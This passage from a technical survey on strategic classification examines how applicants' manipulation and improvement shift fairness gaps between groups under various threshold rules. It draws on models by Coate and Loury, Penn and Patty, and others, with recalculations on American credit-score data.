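A constrained threshold *below* the ordinary one, which achieves fairness through inclusiveness, never has this problem. To be fairer before manipulation, it must already be below the peak, and manipulation only pushes it further down. Estornell and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that the constrained rule is less fair than the ordinary rule over some range of manipulation budgets if and only if its threshold is higher, meaning that it achieves fairness through selectivity.

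Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the constrained threshold will be higher, at least for some weights on fairness. The peak of the gap must be below the most accurate threshold, so that the advantaged group is over-represented among people who only just get in. (The printed lemma places the most accurate threshold where the chance of being qualified equals the base rate. Its proof gives one half, which is correct when both errors weigh the same.)

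The stricter rule also resists manipulation better. If original scores separate qualified and unqualified people perfectly, Theorem 3 shows that enough manipulation makes the constrained rule more accurate than the ordinary one. An institution that adopted it for fairness could improve accuracy but widen the gap between groups.

Estornell and colleagues checked how often the condition holds in data on reoffending, law students' bar exams and crime in American communities, with groups defined by race. They paired each of four features per dataset with each of three measures of fairness: selection rates, true-positive rates and false-positive rates. The constrained threshold was higher in 30 of the 36 combinations. When they used many features at once, reversals were common in the law-school and community data but absent or nearly absent in the reoffending data, where group membership was less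 closely tied to the features that predicted the outcome.

The 30 cases are simulations that assume people can change the features freely, which is hard to imagine for some features, such as the number of offences someone committed as a juvenile or the proportion of two-parent homes in a community. They show that real distributions often have the shape the theorem requires, which is weaker evidence than 30 observed reversals would be.

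The result doesn't always hold for group-specific thresholds. In the example, thresholds of 1.5 for the advantaged group and 0.5 for the disadvantaged group accept 31 per cent of each. If everyone can add 1 point, both rates rise to 69 per cent. If members of the disadvantaged group can add only half a point, their rate rises to just 50 per cent. With separate thresholds, manipulation reopens the gap only if the groups' costs differ or their distributions have different shapes.

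### Random thresholds

Keswani and Celis report that Braverman and Garg propose using noisy features to reduce disparities in selection rates. Adding noise to a score has the same effect as drawing a random threshold for each applicant. If people have to manipulate before the draw, an extra point raises their chance of acceptance only a little and may no longer be worth its cost.

In Hu and colleagues' setting, raising a score by one point costs members of A a tenth of the value of acceptance and members of B a quarter. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range slightly more than 10 points wide, each extra point raises the chance of acceptance by less than a tenth, so nobody in either group manipulates. The decision maker can then centre the range on the true cut-off of 50. Both groups have the same selection rate, and mistakes affect about 2.5 per cent of each group,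 compared with 3 per cent at a fixed shared threshold of 57.

A little noise, however, can widen the selection-rate gap. A range 5 points wide, centred on 57, stops all the manipulators in B but only a quarter of those in A. The rest now aim for the top of the range to be safe, and the gap grows from 6 to 7.5 percentage points.

Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, use random thresholds for another purpose, individual fairness, which requires that people with similar features receive similar treatment. A fixed threshold violates this when people can manipulate their features. Someone who can just reach the threshold with effort worth nearly as much as acceptance gets in, while someone with a slightly lower score makes no effort and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili prove that a random threshold treats similar people similarly if it is not too likely to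 fall within any narrow range. They use linear programming to find the most accurate distribution that meets this condition.

In this model, people respond after learning which threshold applies to them, so randomness spreads manipulation across more people instead of deterring it. Randomness also does little to narrow the gap between groups. On credit scores of Black and White borrowers, the strictest limit reduced measured individual unfairness from 4.4 to 0.1, but the selection-rate gap stayed at 0.355. On law-school data, the gap rose from 0.443 to 0.476, then fell to 0.350 under stricter limits. Accuracy fell much more on the law-school data than on the credit data, with the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) dropping from 0.680 to 0.545.

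Limiting the gap in selection rates brings the groups closer together but lowers the F1 score. On credit scores, two fixed thresholds gave a gap of 0.115 and an F1 score of 0.857. Random thresholds with almost the same gap scored 0.818, and reducing the gap to 0.050 lowered the score to 0.756. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* points out that a rule can select groups at equal rates and still accept one person while rejecting a nearly identical member of the same group.

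### Hidden thresholds

A decision maker might instead keep its group-specific thresholds secret. Lv and colleagues argue that publishing the thresholds can lead to fairness reversal, but that when they are hidden, fewer qualified people are accepted and both groups spend more on manipulation. In their model, people who don't know the thresholds assume that a single one applies to everyone. The true threshold is higher than they assume for the advantaged group and lower for the disadvantaged group.

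An example shows how such a mistake affects the gap. Scores in Group A are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and those in Group B from −10 to 90. Thresholds of 60 for A and 50 for B accept 40 per cent of each group when nobody manipulates. Everyone can add up to 10 points. If the thresholds are public, both selection rates rise to 50 per cent. If they are secret and everyone aims for 55, nobody in A gains by manipulating and A's rate stays at 40 per cent, but B's rises to 45 per cent. Compared with public thresholds, secrecy lowers both rates and creates a gap of 5 percentage points in favour of B, the disadvantaged group.

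The claim about costs is less secure. Lv and colleagues' proof assumes that people first move to the threshold they expect and then to the real one, so by the triangle inequality they travel at least as far as if they had gone directly. For Group A, the two distances are equal. Someone with a score of 52 who climbs to 55 and then to 60 covers the same 8 points as someone who goes straight to 60. For Group B, the proof adds the cost of moving back down from 55 to 50, but nobody who has already been accepted would do that. Members of B do still bear the cost of climbing 5 unnecessary points.

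The squared-distance cost that Lv and colleagues use elsewhere in the same paper also violates the triangle inequality. The cost of gaining 10 points is 10² = 100 in one move but 5² + 5² = 50 in two equal moves, so secrecy could halve the cost for a member of Group A.

Secrecy also changes who manipulates. In the example, members of A with scores between 45 and 50 would have known that 60 was out of reach, but now they raise their scores to 55 and fail. Members of B between 40 and 45 could have reached 50 but don't try. If each point costs the same and people get only one attempt, total spending in each group is the same as with public thresholds, but applicants get fewer places. If the members of A who fail try again, total spending in that group rises, because some of them would never have started had they known the threshold.

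Lv and colleagues propose a compromise in which the decision maker publishes a list of fairness constraints it might be using, and people work out which one applies from repeated acceptances and rejections. In simulations with data on credit-card defaults, incomes, diabetes and mobile payments, this produced smaller gaps than full disclosure did.

The advantage may not last, because Lv and colleagues also prove that people eventually identify the true constraint. In their results, the gap grew slowly as people learned. It rose from 0.170 after 5 rounds to 0.188 after 40 with the slowest learning rate, and from 0.182 to 0.196 with the fastest. The measure of how many qualified people get in also rose, from 0.545 to 0.573 with the slowest rate and from 0.561 to 0.597 with the fastest. Few colleges or lenders allow 40 attempts, but applicants have other ways to learn. In *Beyond Independent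 Manipulation*, for example, they copy people like themselves who have already been accepted.

Partial information can also affect groups differently when the rule is the same for everyone. Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, in *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning*, study people who see a noisy version of a scoring formula and change their features to raise their scores. There is no threshold, and costs rise with the square of the change. If people treat the noisy formula as accurate, noise does not affect the average difference in score gains between groups, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. But noise makes people waste money, and the group with lower costs wastes more because it makes larger changes.

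With one feature, the average net benefit to a group is (w² − σ²)/2a, where w is the feature's true weight, σ² is the variance of the noise and a measures the group's costs. When σ equals w, the difference between the groups disappears because neither gains from manipulating on average. With more noise, both groups lose, and the low-cost group loses more. Avasarala and colleagues find that differences remain bounded when people combine the noisy information with prior beliefs, and are often smallest when the decision maker is partly transparent.

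The table shows which way the gap moves under each set of assumptions. The first row uses original scores, and the other rows about acceptances count successful manipulators.

| Assumptions | Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-cost impostors; public group-specific thresholds; disadvantaged group below break-even, advantaged group above | Decision maker anticipates manipulation | Selection-rate and true-positive gaps widen |
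| Cost rises with distance and is higher for the disadvantaged group; score reveals qualification; shared threshold | Decision maker anticipates manipulation | True-positive gap can open; selection-rate gap unchanged if scores spread evenly and each point costs the same |
| Same costs and scores, but separate thresholds | Decision maker anticipates manipulation | Both gaps close if the true cut-off and original scores are the same in both groups |
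| Same costs and scores; shared threshold | Subsidy for the disadvantaged group | Can narrow while both groups become worse off |
| Constant cost per point; disadvantaged group has lower scores; shared threshold | Threshold rises | Difference in burden widens |
| Equal distance-based costs; shared threshold | Fairness constraint raises the threshold | Wider than under the ordinary rule for some manipulation budgets |
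| Equal distance-based costs; shared threshold | Fairness constraint lowers the threshold | Never wider than under the ordinary rule |
| Unequal distance-based costs; people manipulate before a random threshold is drawn | More noise | Can widen at first; disappears with enough noise if original scores match |
| People manipulate after a random threshold is drawn | Stricter individual fairness | No consistent direction |
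| Equal distance-based costs; group-specific thresholds; people expect a shared one | Thresholds become secret | Moves in favour of the disadvantaged group in the example |
| Unequal costs; noisy scoring formula taken at face value | More noise | Gap in score gains unchanged; gap in net benefit shrinks, then reverses |

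## When the rule changes who is qualified

Most of the models so far treat base rates as fixed. If unequal base rates cause the conflict between discouraging manipulation and narrowing the gap, a rule that made base rates more equal would ease that conflict. Rules affect base rates because people decide whether to study or train partly based on how much it will help them get accepted. But a rule can also push base rates apart, even when the two groups start out identical.

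### Beliefs that make themselves true

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, study employers who assign workers to a better or a worse job. Workers first decide whether to become qualified for the better job, at a cost that varies from person to person. An employer then sees each worker's group and a noisy score, such as a test result, but not whether the worker is qualified. Costs and scores follow the same distributions in both groups. The employer sets each group's threshold as a non-anticipating decision maker would, so it sets a higher threshold for a group when it believes fewer of that group's members are qualified.

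Becoming qualified raises a worker's chance of getting the better job by Δ(θ), which is also how much hiring an impostor raises it in the impostor model. The gain is therefore largest at the manipulation peak and very small when the threshold is very strict or very lax.

Moving a threshold away from the peak therefore discourages learning as well as faking. In the earlier example with base rates of 0.7 and 0.3, a decision maker who anticipated impostors reduced people's gain from hiring one from 0.28 to 0.20 in Group A and to 0.13 in Group B. If people could also have qualified honestly, their gain from doing so would have fallen by the same amounts, and so by more in Group B, the disadvantaged group.

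The following example shows how identical groups can end up with different base rates. The job is worth 1 to every worker. In both groups, 10 per cent of workers can qualify at a cost of 0.10, another 15 per cent at 0.20 and another 45 per cent at 0.25. Qualifying costs everyone else more than 0.38, which is the most they can gain from it. Scores follow the normal distributions of the running example, and both kinds of error have equal weight.

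If employers believe that 70 per cent of Group A are qualified, they set a threshold of −0.35. The gain from qualifying is then 0.28, so the 70 per cent of the group with a cost of 0.25 or less qualify. If employers believe that only 25 per cent of Group B are qualified, they set a threshold of 1.60, the gain is 0.22, and 25 per cent qualify. Employers are right about both groups, although the groups differ only in what employers believe about them.

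An employer earns 0.45 per head from Group A and only 0.03 from Group B, so it would be better off if more members of B qualified. But there are many employers, and workers decide whether to qualify before they know which one they will meet, so no single employer can change Group B's base rate by lowering its own threshold.

### When a requirement of equal selection backfires

Coate and Loury then require employers to assign the same share of each group to the better job. Suppose Group B is so small that employers barely change Group A's threshold and still accept about 83 per cent of its members. Employers believe that 25 per cent of Group B are qualified, so they have to lower its threshold from 1.60 to −0.78 to accept the same share. At this threshold 78 per cent of unqualified workers pass, and the gain from qualifying falls from 0.22 to 0.18. Workers with a cost of 0.20 stop qualifying,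 which reduces the base rate to 10 per cent. High scores then become rarer in Group B, and employers have to lower the threshold again, to −0.89. The gain falls to 0.16, but workers with a cost of 0.10 still qualify, so the base rate stays at 10 per cent.

If the groups are equally large, the same requirement works well. Employers compromise by raising Group A's threshold to 0.87 and lowering Group B's to 0.39. Group B's new threshold is close to the peak, so the gain from qualifying in that group rises to 0.38 and 70 per cent of its members qualify. Once employers learn this, they choose the same threshold for both groups of their own accord, and the requirement is no longer needed. The table shows the outcome of each case.

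| Rule | Threshold, A / B | Gain from qualifying, A / B | Base rate, A / B | Selection rate, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | −0.35 / 1.60 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.70 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 0.11 |
| Equal selection rates; B very small | −0.35 / −0.89 | 0.28 / 0.16 | 0.70 / 0.10 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Equal selection rates; groups equally large | −0.35 / −0.35 | 0.28 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.83 / 0.83 |

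Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008), in *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, call the bad outcome "patronising" and the good one "benign", and consider both equally plausible in theory. Coate and Loury add that if one group starts with fewer advantages, the requirement can widen the performance gap even when employers hold no false or self-confirming beliefs about that group.

They consider it more reliable to reward workers directly for getting the better job, because employers then have no reason to lower the standard. In the example, a bonus worth 15 per cent of the job's value would raise the gain from qualifying in Group B from 0.22 to just over 0.25, enough for 70 per cent of the group to qualify. Employers would then lower the threshold to −0.35, and the bonus could stop.

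Real employers and workers may not adjust so smoothly. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) subsidised firms in a laboratory labour market for hiring workers from the group they had been discriminating against. The subsidies almost eliminated discriminatory hiring, but few of the benefits lasted once the subsidies ended. The experiment subsidised firms, so it doesn't test Coate and Loury's preferred policy of paying workers.

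### Separate rules can free a group or trap it

In Coate and Loury's model, a given score means the same thing in both groups. Liu, Wilson and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2019). In their model, an institution repeatedly updates its rule to suit the current base rates, and people respond by deciding whether to qualify. They look for equilibria, where neither the rule nor the base rates change, and ask which are stable, meaning that the process returns to them after a small disturbance.

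If some rule identifies qualified people perfectly in both groups, there is only one equilibrium in which anyone qualifies, and in it base rates are as high as they can be. Problems arise when each group has a different perfect rule but the institution has to use one rule for both. Suppose the scores of qualified members of Group A are spread evenly between 0.7 and 1, and those of unqualified members between 0 and 0.7. In Group B the dividing line is 0.4, perhaps because the test understates what its members can do. The groups are equally large, accepting an unqualified person counts as much as rejecting a qualified one, and 60 per cent of either group would qualify under a perfect rule.

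A shared threshold of 0.7 classifies Group A perfectly, and 60 per cent of A qualify, but it rejects half of Group B's qualified members, so only 30 per cent of B become qualified. A shared threshold of 0.4 classifies Group B perfectly, but many members of Group A can pass it without being qualified, so only 34 per cent of A become qualified. Both are stable equilibria. There is also an equilibrium at about 0.54 in which 46 per cent of each group qualify, but the slightest difference in base rates makes the institution switch to 0.4 or 0.7. With separate thresholds of 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, 60 per cent of both groups qualify, so in this case group-specific thresholds equalise base rates at their highest possible level. (The printed proposition gives the limits on the value of acceptance in the wrong order, and this example satisfies them once they are swapped.)

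When even the best rule for a group makes mistakes, the group can have several equilibria, as Group B does in the hiring example. Separate thresholds can then keep the group in a bad equilibrium. If the law required a single threshold in that example and the groups were equally large, employers would start with a threshold of 0.60. The gain from qualifying would be 0.38, and Group B's base rate would rise to 70 per cent. If Group B were very small, it would face Group A's threshold of −0.35, with the same result. A shared threshold therefore works where requiring equal selection rates failed, but only because scores mean the same thing in both groups.

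Liu and colleagues used American credit scores to simulate a separate rule for each group. When costs were evenly spread, separate rules raised the final base rates of White and Asian borrowers and lowered those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, in each case by less than 3 percentage points. When costs were bunched around two levels, the effect could be much larger and depended on the starting base rates.

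They also find that subsidising the cost of qualifying creates an equilibrium with a higher base rate, whether or not a perfect rule exists. This differs from the test-preparation subsidy that Hu and colleagues studied, which paid for manipulation and could leave both groups worse off. But the process doesn't always reach the better equilibrium. In one simulation, a very large subsidy for Black borrowers made their base rate cycle instead of settling, and its average was lower than under a smaller subsidy. Large subsidies for one group also sometimes reduced the base rates of other groups.

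### The rule that gets most people to comply

The decision makers discussed so far want to accept the right people. A government might care more about how many people become qualified, or how many obey the law. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) studies a court that chooses its standard of guilt to minimise crime. The same reasoning applies to lending or hiring.

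People in their model compare the net benefit of a crime with the added risk of punishment. Committing a crime raises a person's risk of a guilty verdict, and the size of this increase is the disincentive to offend. In each group, the crime rate is the share of people whose net benefit, as a fraction of the penalty, is at least as large as the disincentive. That share may differ between groups, for instance because one has better legal jobs available, but in every group the court minimises crime by making the disincentive as large as possible.

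To do this, the court should convict whenever the evidence is more likely to come from a guilty person than from an innocent one. If evidence depends on guilt in the same way in both groups, the best standard is the same for both, and so are both kinds of error rate (Theorem 3.1). A court that only wanted to avoid mistakes would also use the group's crime rate, since it helps predict guilt. But people can't change which group they belong to, so punishing them for it doesn't discourage crime.

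The rule that leads the most people to become qualified sets both groups' thresholds where the densities of qualified and unqualified scores cross. In the running example this is 0.5, which closes the true-positive gap but is also the threshold at which unqualified people manipulate most. This rule does not equalise base rates, since the groups may still differ in how hard it is to qualify.

If scores are more informative for one group, the best rule no longer equalises error rates. Suppose qualified members of Group B have a mean score of 4 and those of Group A still have a mean of 1. The best thresholds are then 2 for Group B and 0.5 for Group A, and the true-positive rates are 0.98 and 0.69. Jung and colleagues show that in such cases, for normal and some other distributions, requiring equal false-positive or equal false-negative rates leads to more crime than having no requirement. They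 suggest looking first at why the evidence is worse for one group.

They also consider requiring equal crime rates, which means equalising base rates directly. If the court can create the same maximum disincentive in both groups, it can equalise crime rates only by weakening the disincentive in the more law-abiding group until its crime rate rises to match the other group's. Requiring equal crime rates leads to less crime than requiring equal disincentives only if the evidence is sufficiently better in the group more inclined to offend.

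Police can equalize crime rates between groups without being required to. Officers who want to make as many successful searches as possible concentrate on whichever group offends more until the two rates are the same. But depending on how the benefits of crime are distributed, this way of dividing police effort can lead to more crime overall than any other.

### Why a stricter threshold can encourage improvement

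In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, everyone, whether qualified or not, can manipulate, improve or do nothing. People know their own scores, and manipulation and improvement each add a random amount. Improvement costs more but tends to add more, and an unqualified person who chooses it always becomes qualified.

When improving takes little enough effort to be worthwhile, people just below the threshold manipulate their scores instead, because a small boost will probably be enough. People further away improve, and those furthest away do nothing. As a simplified example, suppose cheating always adds 10 points and studying always adds 30, and both are worth the effort if they lead to acceptance. Unqualified people's scores are spread evenly from 40 to 60. At a threshold of 60, those above 50 cheat and the rest study. At a threshold of 70, cheating no longer gets any of them in, so they all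 study. A threshold of 80 is too high, because people below 50 can't reach it even by studying, so they give up.

Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's Proposition 8 describes the first of these increases. An anticipating firm sets a higher threshold, which reduces manipulation by unqualified people and makes everyone improve more. However, some qualified people who used to pass without effort now have to work to gain a few extra points.

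The result about improvement can fail in groups below break-even if the proposition's conditions on scores and boosts don't hold. When it fails, the firm raises the threshold so far to keep out manipulators that fewer unqualified people find it worthwhile to improve. This is a serious limitation because the disadvantaged group usually has the lower base rate.

In Xie and colleagues' imitation model, by contrast, lower thresholds often encourage improvement. People in the model have no starting score, so a higher threshold can't exclude those who cheat while still letting those who study pass. Raising a lax threshold mainly hurts people who study and fail, which makes cheating more attractive by comparison. Whether to raise or lower the threshold therefore depends partly on whether people know how far they are from it when they choose between studying and cheating.

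Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's Corollary 9 gives a version of the patronising outcome. If a fairness constraint raises the advantaged group's threshold and lowers the disadvantaged group's, the first group improves more and the second improves less. In the example, lowering Group B's threshold from 70 to 60 would lead half of its unqualified members to cheat instead of study. The constraint can therefore narrow the gap in acceptance while widening the one in base rates.

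The corollary covers both kinds of firm, but the danger is greater with a non-anticipating firm, which equalises rates on the original scores and so doesn't account for a lower threshold removing a reason to study. An anticipating firm can expect some members of the disadvantaged group to improve, and in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's credit-score calculations it needs a much smaller cut in the threshold to equalise selection rates.

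### Different stakes for the same decision

A decision maker can also change what acceptance is worth. Penn and Patty call this the stakes of a decision, such as the size of a fine or benefit. In their model, people comply with a requirement if the cost is no more than r(TPR − FPR), where r is the stakes, TPR is the share of compliant people who receive a favourable decision, and FPR is the share of non-compliant people who do. Higher stakes can make up for higher compliance costs in one group.

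The first of the two stages in Penn and Patty's construction equalises error rates, even if the test works better for one group. Suppose a cut-off passes 90 per cent of compliant and 30 per cent of non-compliant people in Group A, but 70 and 30 per cent in Group B. The decision maker accepts everyone above the cut-off in Group B and, by lottery, 29 per cent of those below it. In Group A, it accepts 83 per cent of those above and 36 per cent of those below, also by lottery. In both groups, 79 per cent of compliant people and 50 per cent of non-compliant people are now accepted. Equalising the rates makes the test much less accurate, and one in six people above the cut-off in Group A is rejected by lottery. Penn and Patty chose this method because it is easy to analyse, and they don't recommend it as a policy.

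The second stage sets each group's stakes so that equal shares comply. In one example, the cost of complying is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 in Group A and 1 in Group B. People with negative costs comply even without incentives, and they make up 50 per cent of Group A and 16 per cent of Group B. Setting the stakes at zero for Group A and 1/(TPR − FPR) for Group B means that 50 per cent of each group complies. With the error rates above, a favourable decision would be worth 3.5 to a member of Group B and nothing to a member of Group A.

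Base rates and error rates are then the same in both groups, so the selection-rate gap and the true-positive gap are zero. A favourable decision is also equally strong evidence that a person complied, whichever group they belong to. No informative rule can achieve all of this while base rates differ. But two people who behave identically and receive the same decision now get different rewards. Penn and Patty point to income-scaled penalties and means-tested benefits as familiar cases of unequal consequences, though these depend on a person's means and not on race or sex.

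Equalising compliance requires unequal stakes if costs are higher throughout one group's distribution, as they are here. If the two cost distributions cross, the same stakes can equalise compliance, though not always in a desirable way. In a second example, Group A's costs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and Group B's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. High enough stakes raise compliance from 50 per cent in Group A and 16 per cent in Group B to 84 per cent in both. In a third, Group A's costs have a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and Group B's have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Equal stakes equalise compliance only if they *penalise* it, which reduces it from 84 per cent in Group A and 50 per cent in Group B to 16 per cent in both.

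In Penn and Patty's model, people choose only between complying and not complying, so nobody can fake compliance. If people could hire impostors, higher stakes would make that more worthwhile too. An unqualified person would hire one whenever the cost was no more than r times Δ(θ), so doubling the stakes for Group B would double the most its members would pay. Where hiring an impostor costs less than qualifying, raising the stakes to correct unequal base rates could mostly increase manipulation in the group it was meant to help.

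## Calculations on credit-score data

Several of these papers test their models on the same American credit scores, taken from a 2007 Federal Reserve report to Congress. Two start from the same gap of 0.136 between the true-positive rates of Caucasian and African American borrowers. A lender that anticipates manipulation widens this gap to at least 0.355 in one paper and narrows it to 0.055 in the other.

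### What the data contain

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* describes the data as 301,536 scores from the credit agency TransUnion, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. A person counts as having defaulted if any of their accounts went unpaid for 90 days or more during the following 18 to 24 months, and as qualified otherwise.

| Group | Base rate | Share of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 0.758 | 77% |
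| African American | 0.338 | 11% |
| Hispanic | 0.570 | 8% |
| Asian | 0.804 | 5% |

The version that researchers use gives, for each group, the share of people below each score and the share of people at each score who repaid, but it has no records of individual borrowers. Keswani and Celis used these shares to generate about 116,000 artificial white borrowers and 16,000 artificial Black borrowers. Zhang and colleagues fitted two beta distributions for each group, one to the scores of people who repaid and one to the scores of people who defaulted. Zuo and Khalili were still using the data in 2026.

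African Americans who repaid tend to have lower scores than Caucasians who repaid. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* gives 58 as the typical cut-off score for a prime-rate loan. On the fitted curves, 69 per cent of Caucasian repayers score above 58, compared with 28 per cent of African American repayers.

The lender in most of these calculations is much more lenient, because it loses no more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. If it ignores how people respond to its rule, its thresholds are about 22 for Caucasians and 21 for African Americans. It then accepts 97 per cent of the Caucasians and 84 per cent of the African Americans who would repay, which gives the gap of 0.136.

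The data contain no information on how anyone would respond to these thresholds, so the cost of faking an application, the chance of getting caught and the chance of becoming creditworthy through effort are all assumptions.

### The same gap widens or narrows

Zhang and colleagues let people manipulate but not improve. In their main calculation, manipulation costs the average person 83 per cent of the value of acceptance. When they assume lower costs for African Americans, that group's average is 63 per cent. Xie and colleagues let unqualified people try to improve instead of manipulating. They assume that attempts to improve succeed 30 per cent of the time and that the lender catches half of those who manipulate. On average, manipulating and improving cost the same, and the difference between the two costs has the same distribution in every group.

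Figures in the table with three decimal places are published, and the others come from recalculating the examples with the fitted score distributions. The last row multiplies the weight on successful improvement, k₁, by 1.5 for both groups.

| Model | Lender | Threshold, Caucasian / African American | True-positive rate | True-positive gap | Share of unqualified people who manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
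| Manipulation only, same costs | Ignores responses | 22 / 21 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.136 | 0.71 / 0.33 |
| | Anticipates | 11 / 34 | 0.99 / 0.64 | 0.355 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Manipulation only, lower African American costs | Ignores responses | 22 / 21 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.136 | 0.71 / 0.94 |
| | Anticipates | 11 / 47 | 0.99 / 0.44 | 0.556 | 0.10 / 0.07 |
| Manipulation or improvement | Ignores responses | 22 / 21 | 0.97 / 0.84 | 0.136 | 0.331 / 0.513 |
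| | Anticipates | 17 / 13 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.055 | 0.211 / 0.278 |
| | Anticipates, larger k₁ | 14 / 9 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.028 | 0.140 / 0.155 |

In both models, manipulation falls sharply and the threshold for Caucasians falls. In the manipulation-only model, African Americans' base rate is below break-even, so the lender deters manipulation by raising their threshold from 21 to 34, or to 47 if manipulation is easier for them. But in the other model, the lender lowers their threshold to 13, because a low threshold makes honest effort more attractive than cheating, and some people who make that effort become borrowers who repay.

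The selection-rate gap changes in the same way. In the manipulation-only model, it grows from 0.449 to 0.611 with equal costs and to 0.680 when costs are lower for African Americans. Xie and colleagues report that their pattern also holds for selection rates. When their example is recalculated, the gap falls from 0.45 to about 0.36, then to 0.28 with the larger weight.

The extra weight reduces the lender's payoff only slightly. The payoff per African American applicant is 0.171 if the lender ignores responses, 0.203 if it anticipates them and 0.189 with the larger weight. For Caucasians it is 0.698, 0.704 and 0.701. Xie and colleagues find much the same for Asian and Hispanic borrowers, where the true-positive gap falls from 0.089 to 0.047 and then to 0.022. The share who manipulate falls from 11.5 to 2.3 per cent among unqualified Asians and from 32.2 to 7.0 per cent among unqualified Hispanics.

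### Which assumption makes the difference?

The models differ both in the chance of improvement and in whether the lender catches cheats, so either difference could explain the narrower gap. Changing one assumption at a time separates their effects.

Suppose first that the lender in the manipulation-only model catches half of all impostors. With the costs in the first two rows of the table, almost nobody hires an impostor, so the lender has no reason to move its thresholds and the gap stays at about 0.14. Detection alone therefore keeps the gap from widening but does not narrow it.

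Suppose that improvement succeeds 30 per cent of the time but the lender never catches cheaters. Cheating then always gives at least as good a chance of acceptance as trying to improve, so at least half of unqualified people cheat whatever the threshold. The lender does best by accepting every Caucasian applicant but only about 6 per cent of the African American applicants who would repay. The gap of 0.94 is far wider than in Zhang and colleagues' main calculation.

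The outcome changes abruptly when the lender catches fewer cheats. If it catches 20 per cent of them, it accepts almost everyone who would repay in both groups, and the gap is about 0.01. If it catches 15 per cent, it accepts only about 12 per cent of African Americans who would repay, and the gap is 0.88. The narrow gap in Xie and colleagues' results therefore depends on assuming both that effort succeeds reasonably often and that the lender catches a fair share of cheats.

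It also depends on the assumption that every unqualified person who doesn't cheat tries to improve. Under this assumption, the anticipating thresholds raise the African American base rate from 34 to 48 per cent, and the larger k₁ raises it to 51 per cent. Enabling a fifth or more of would-be defaulters to repay would be a remarkable success for a lending rule, and the credit data provide no evidence that a threshold could do it.

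Xie and colleagues tested what happens if the lender misjudges the chance of detection or of successful improvement. They added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 and averaged the results over ten rounds, this time with k₁ at 1.25 times its original value.

| Lender misjudges | Gap, anticipates | Gap, larger k₁ | Share who manipulate, larger k₁, Caucasian / African American |
|---|---|---|---|
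| Success of improvement | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.170 / 0.220 |
| Detection | 0.050 | 0.037 | 0.158 / 0.194 |

The benefits mostly remain when the lender's estimates contain errors. The adjusted gaps are larger than the 0.028 reported without errors, but the smaller weight may account for much of the difference. The tested errors are centred on the true values, and with true detection at 50 per cent they would almost never take the lender's estimate as low as 15 per cent. The tests don't cover a lender that systematically overestimates how many cheats it catches, or errors in the base rates.

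### Cheaper impostors and other pairs of groups

Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation with uniformly distributed costs. These average half the value of acceptance, but in the cases where African Americans have lower costs, theirs average a quarter of it. The table gives the gap between African Americans and each of the other groups.

| Group and measure | Ignores manipulation | Main costs, same / lower for African Americans | Uniform costs, same / lower for African Americans |
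|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian, true-positive | 0.136 | 0.355 / 0.556 | 0.743 / 0.871 |
| Hispanic, true-positive | 0.034 | 0.292 / 0.493 | 0.722 / 0.850 |
| Asian, true-positive | 0.123 | 0.333 / 0.533 | 0.738 / 0.866 |
| Caucasian, selection | 0.449 | 0.611 / 0.680 | 0.794 / 0.838 |
| Hispanic, selection | 0.242 | 0.421 / 0.490 | 0.684 / 0.727 |
| Asian, selection | 0.522 | 0.634 / 0.703 | 0.825 / 0.868 |

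Every gap widens, as expected when African Americans are below break-even and the other group is above it. But how much it widens depends almost entirely on the assumed costs. With uniform costs, the lender accepts about 26 per cent of African Americans who would repay, or 13 per cent if their impostors face lower costs. The Hispanic result is the most striking, because a lender that ignored manipulation would treat repayers in the two groups almost equally.

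Hispanic and African American borrowers are also the pair for which the gap can close. If a default costs twice what a repaid loan earns, the break-even base rate is two thirds, and both groups' base rates are below it. Zhang and colleagues then hold African American manipulation costs fixed, at an average of 67 per cent of the value of acceptance, and gradually lower the costs for Hispanics. As those costs fall, the Hispanic threshold rises, and the gap disappears and then reverses.

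In a recalculation of this case, the original true-positive gap is only about 0.02. With equal costs, anticipating manipulation widens it to about 0.07. The gap closes when the average Hispanic cost falls to about 59 per cent of the value of acceptance, and at 50 per cent African Americans are ahead by about 0.07. The selection-rate gap starts at about 0.21 and shrinks to 0.14 even with equal costs, but reversing it requires much lower manipulation costs. Zhang and colleagues find a similar closing and reversal with uniform costs.

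Closing the true-positive gap benefits neither group. The lender then accepts about 43 per cent of repayers in each group, whereas a lender that ignored manipulation would accept roughly 80 per cent.

### Requiring equal rates

Zhang and colleagues also use the data to look for cases in which a lender that ignores manipulation gets a higher actual payoff from both groups under the equal opportunity fairness constraint. They find two, both with Caucasian and Asian borrowers.

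| Break-even base rate | Caucasian payoff, without / with constraint | Asian payoff, without / with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.800 | −0.190 / −0.189 | 0.024 / 0.034 |
| 0.756 | 0.396 / 0.397 | 0.181 / 0.201 |

The first case requires a group with the higher base rate but the lower true-positive rate. Asian borrowers fit this description, since a larger share of them repay but the lender accepts a slightly smaller share of those who would. The rest of the set-up depends on a narrow choice of break-even rate. In the first case, this rate has to fall between base rates of 0.758 and 0.804, and in the second it is only 0.002 below the Caucasian base rate. The Caucasian payoff rises by only 0.001 in each case, and in the first the lender would do better to reject all Caucasians.

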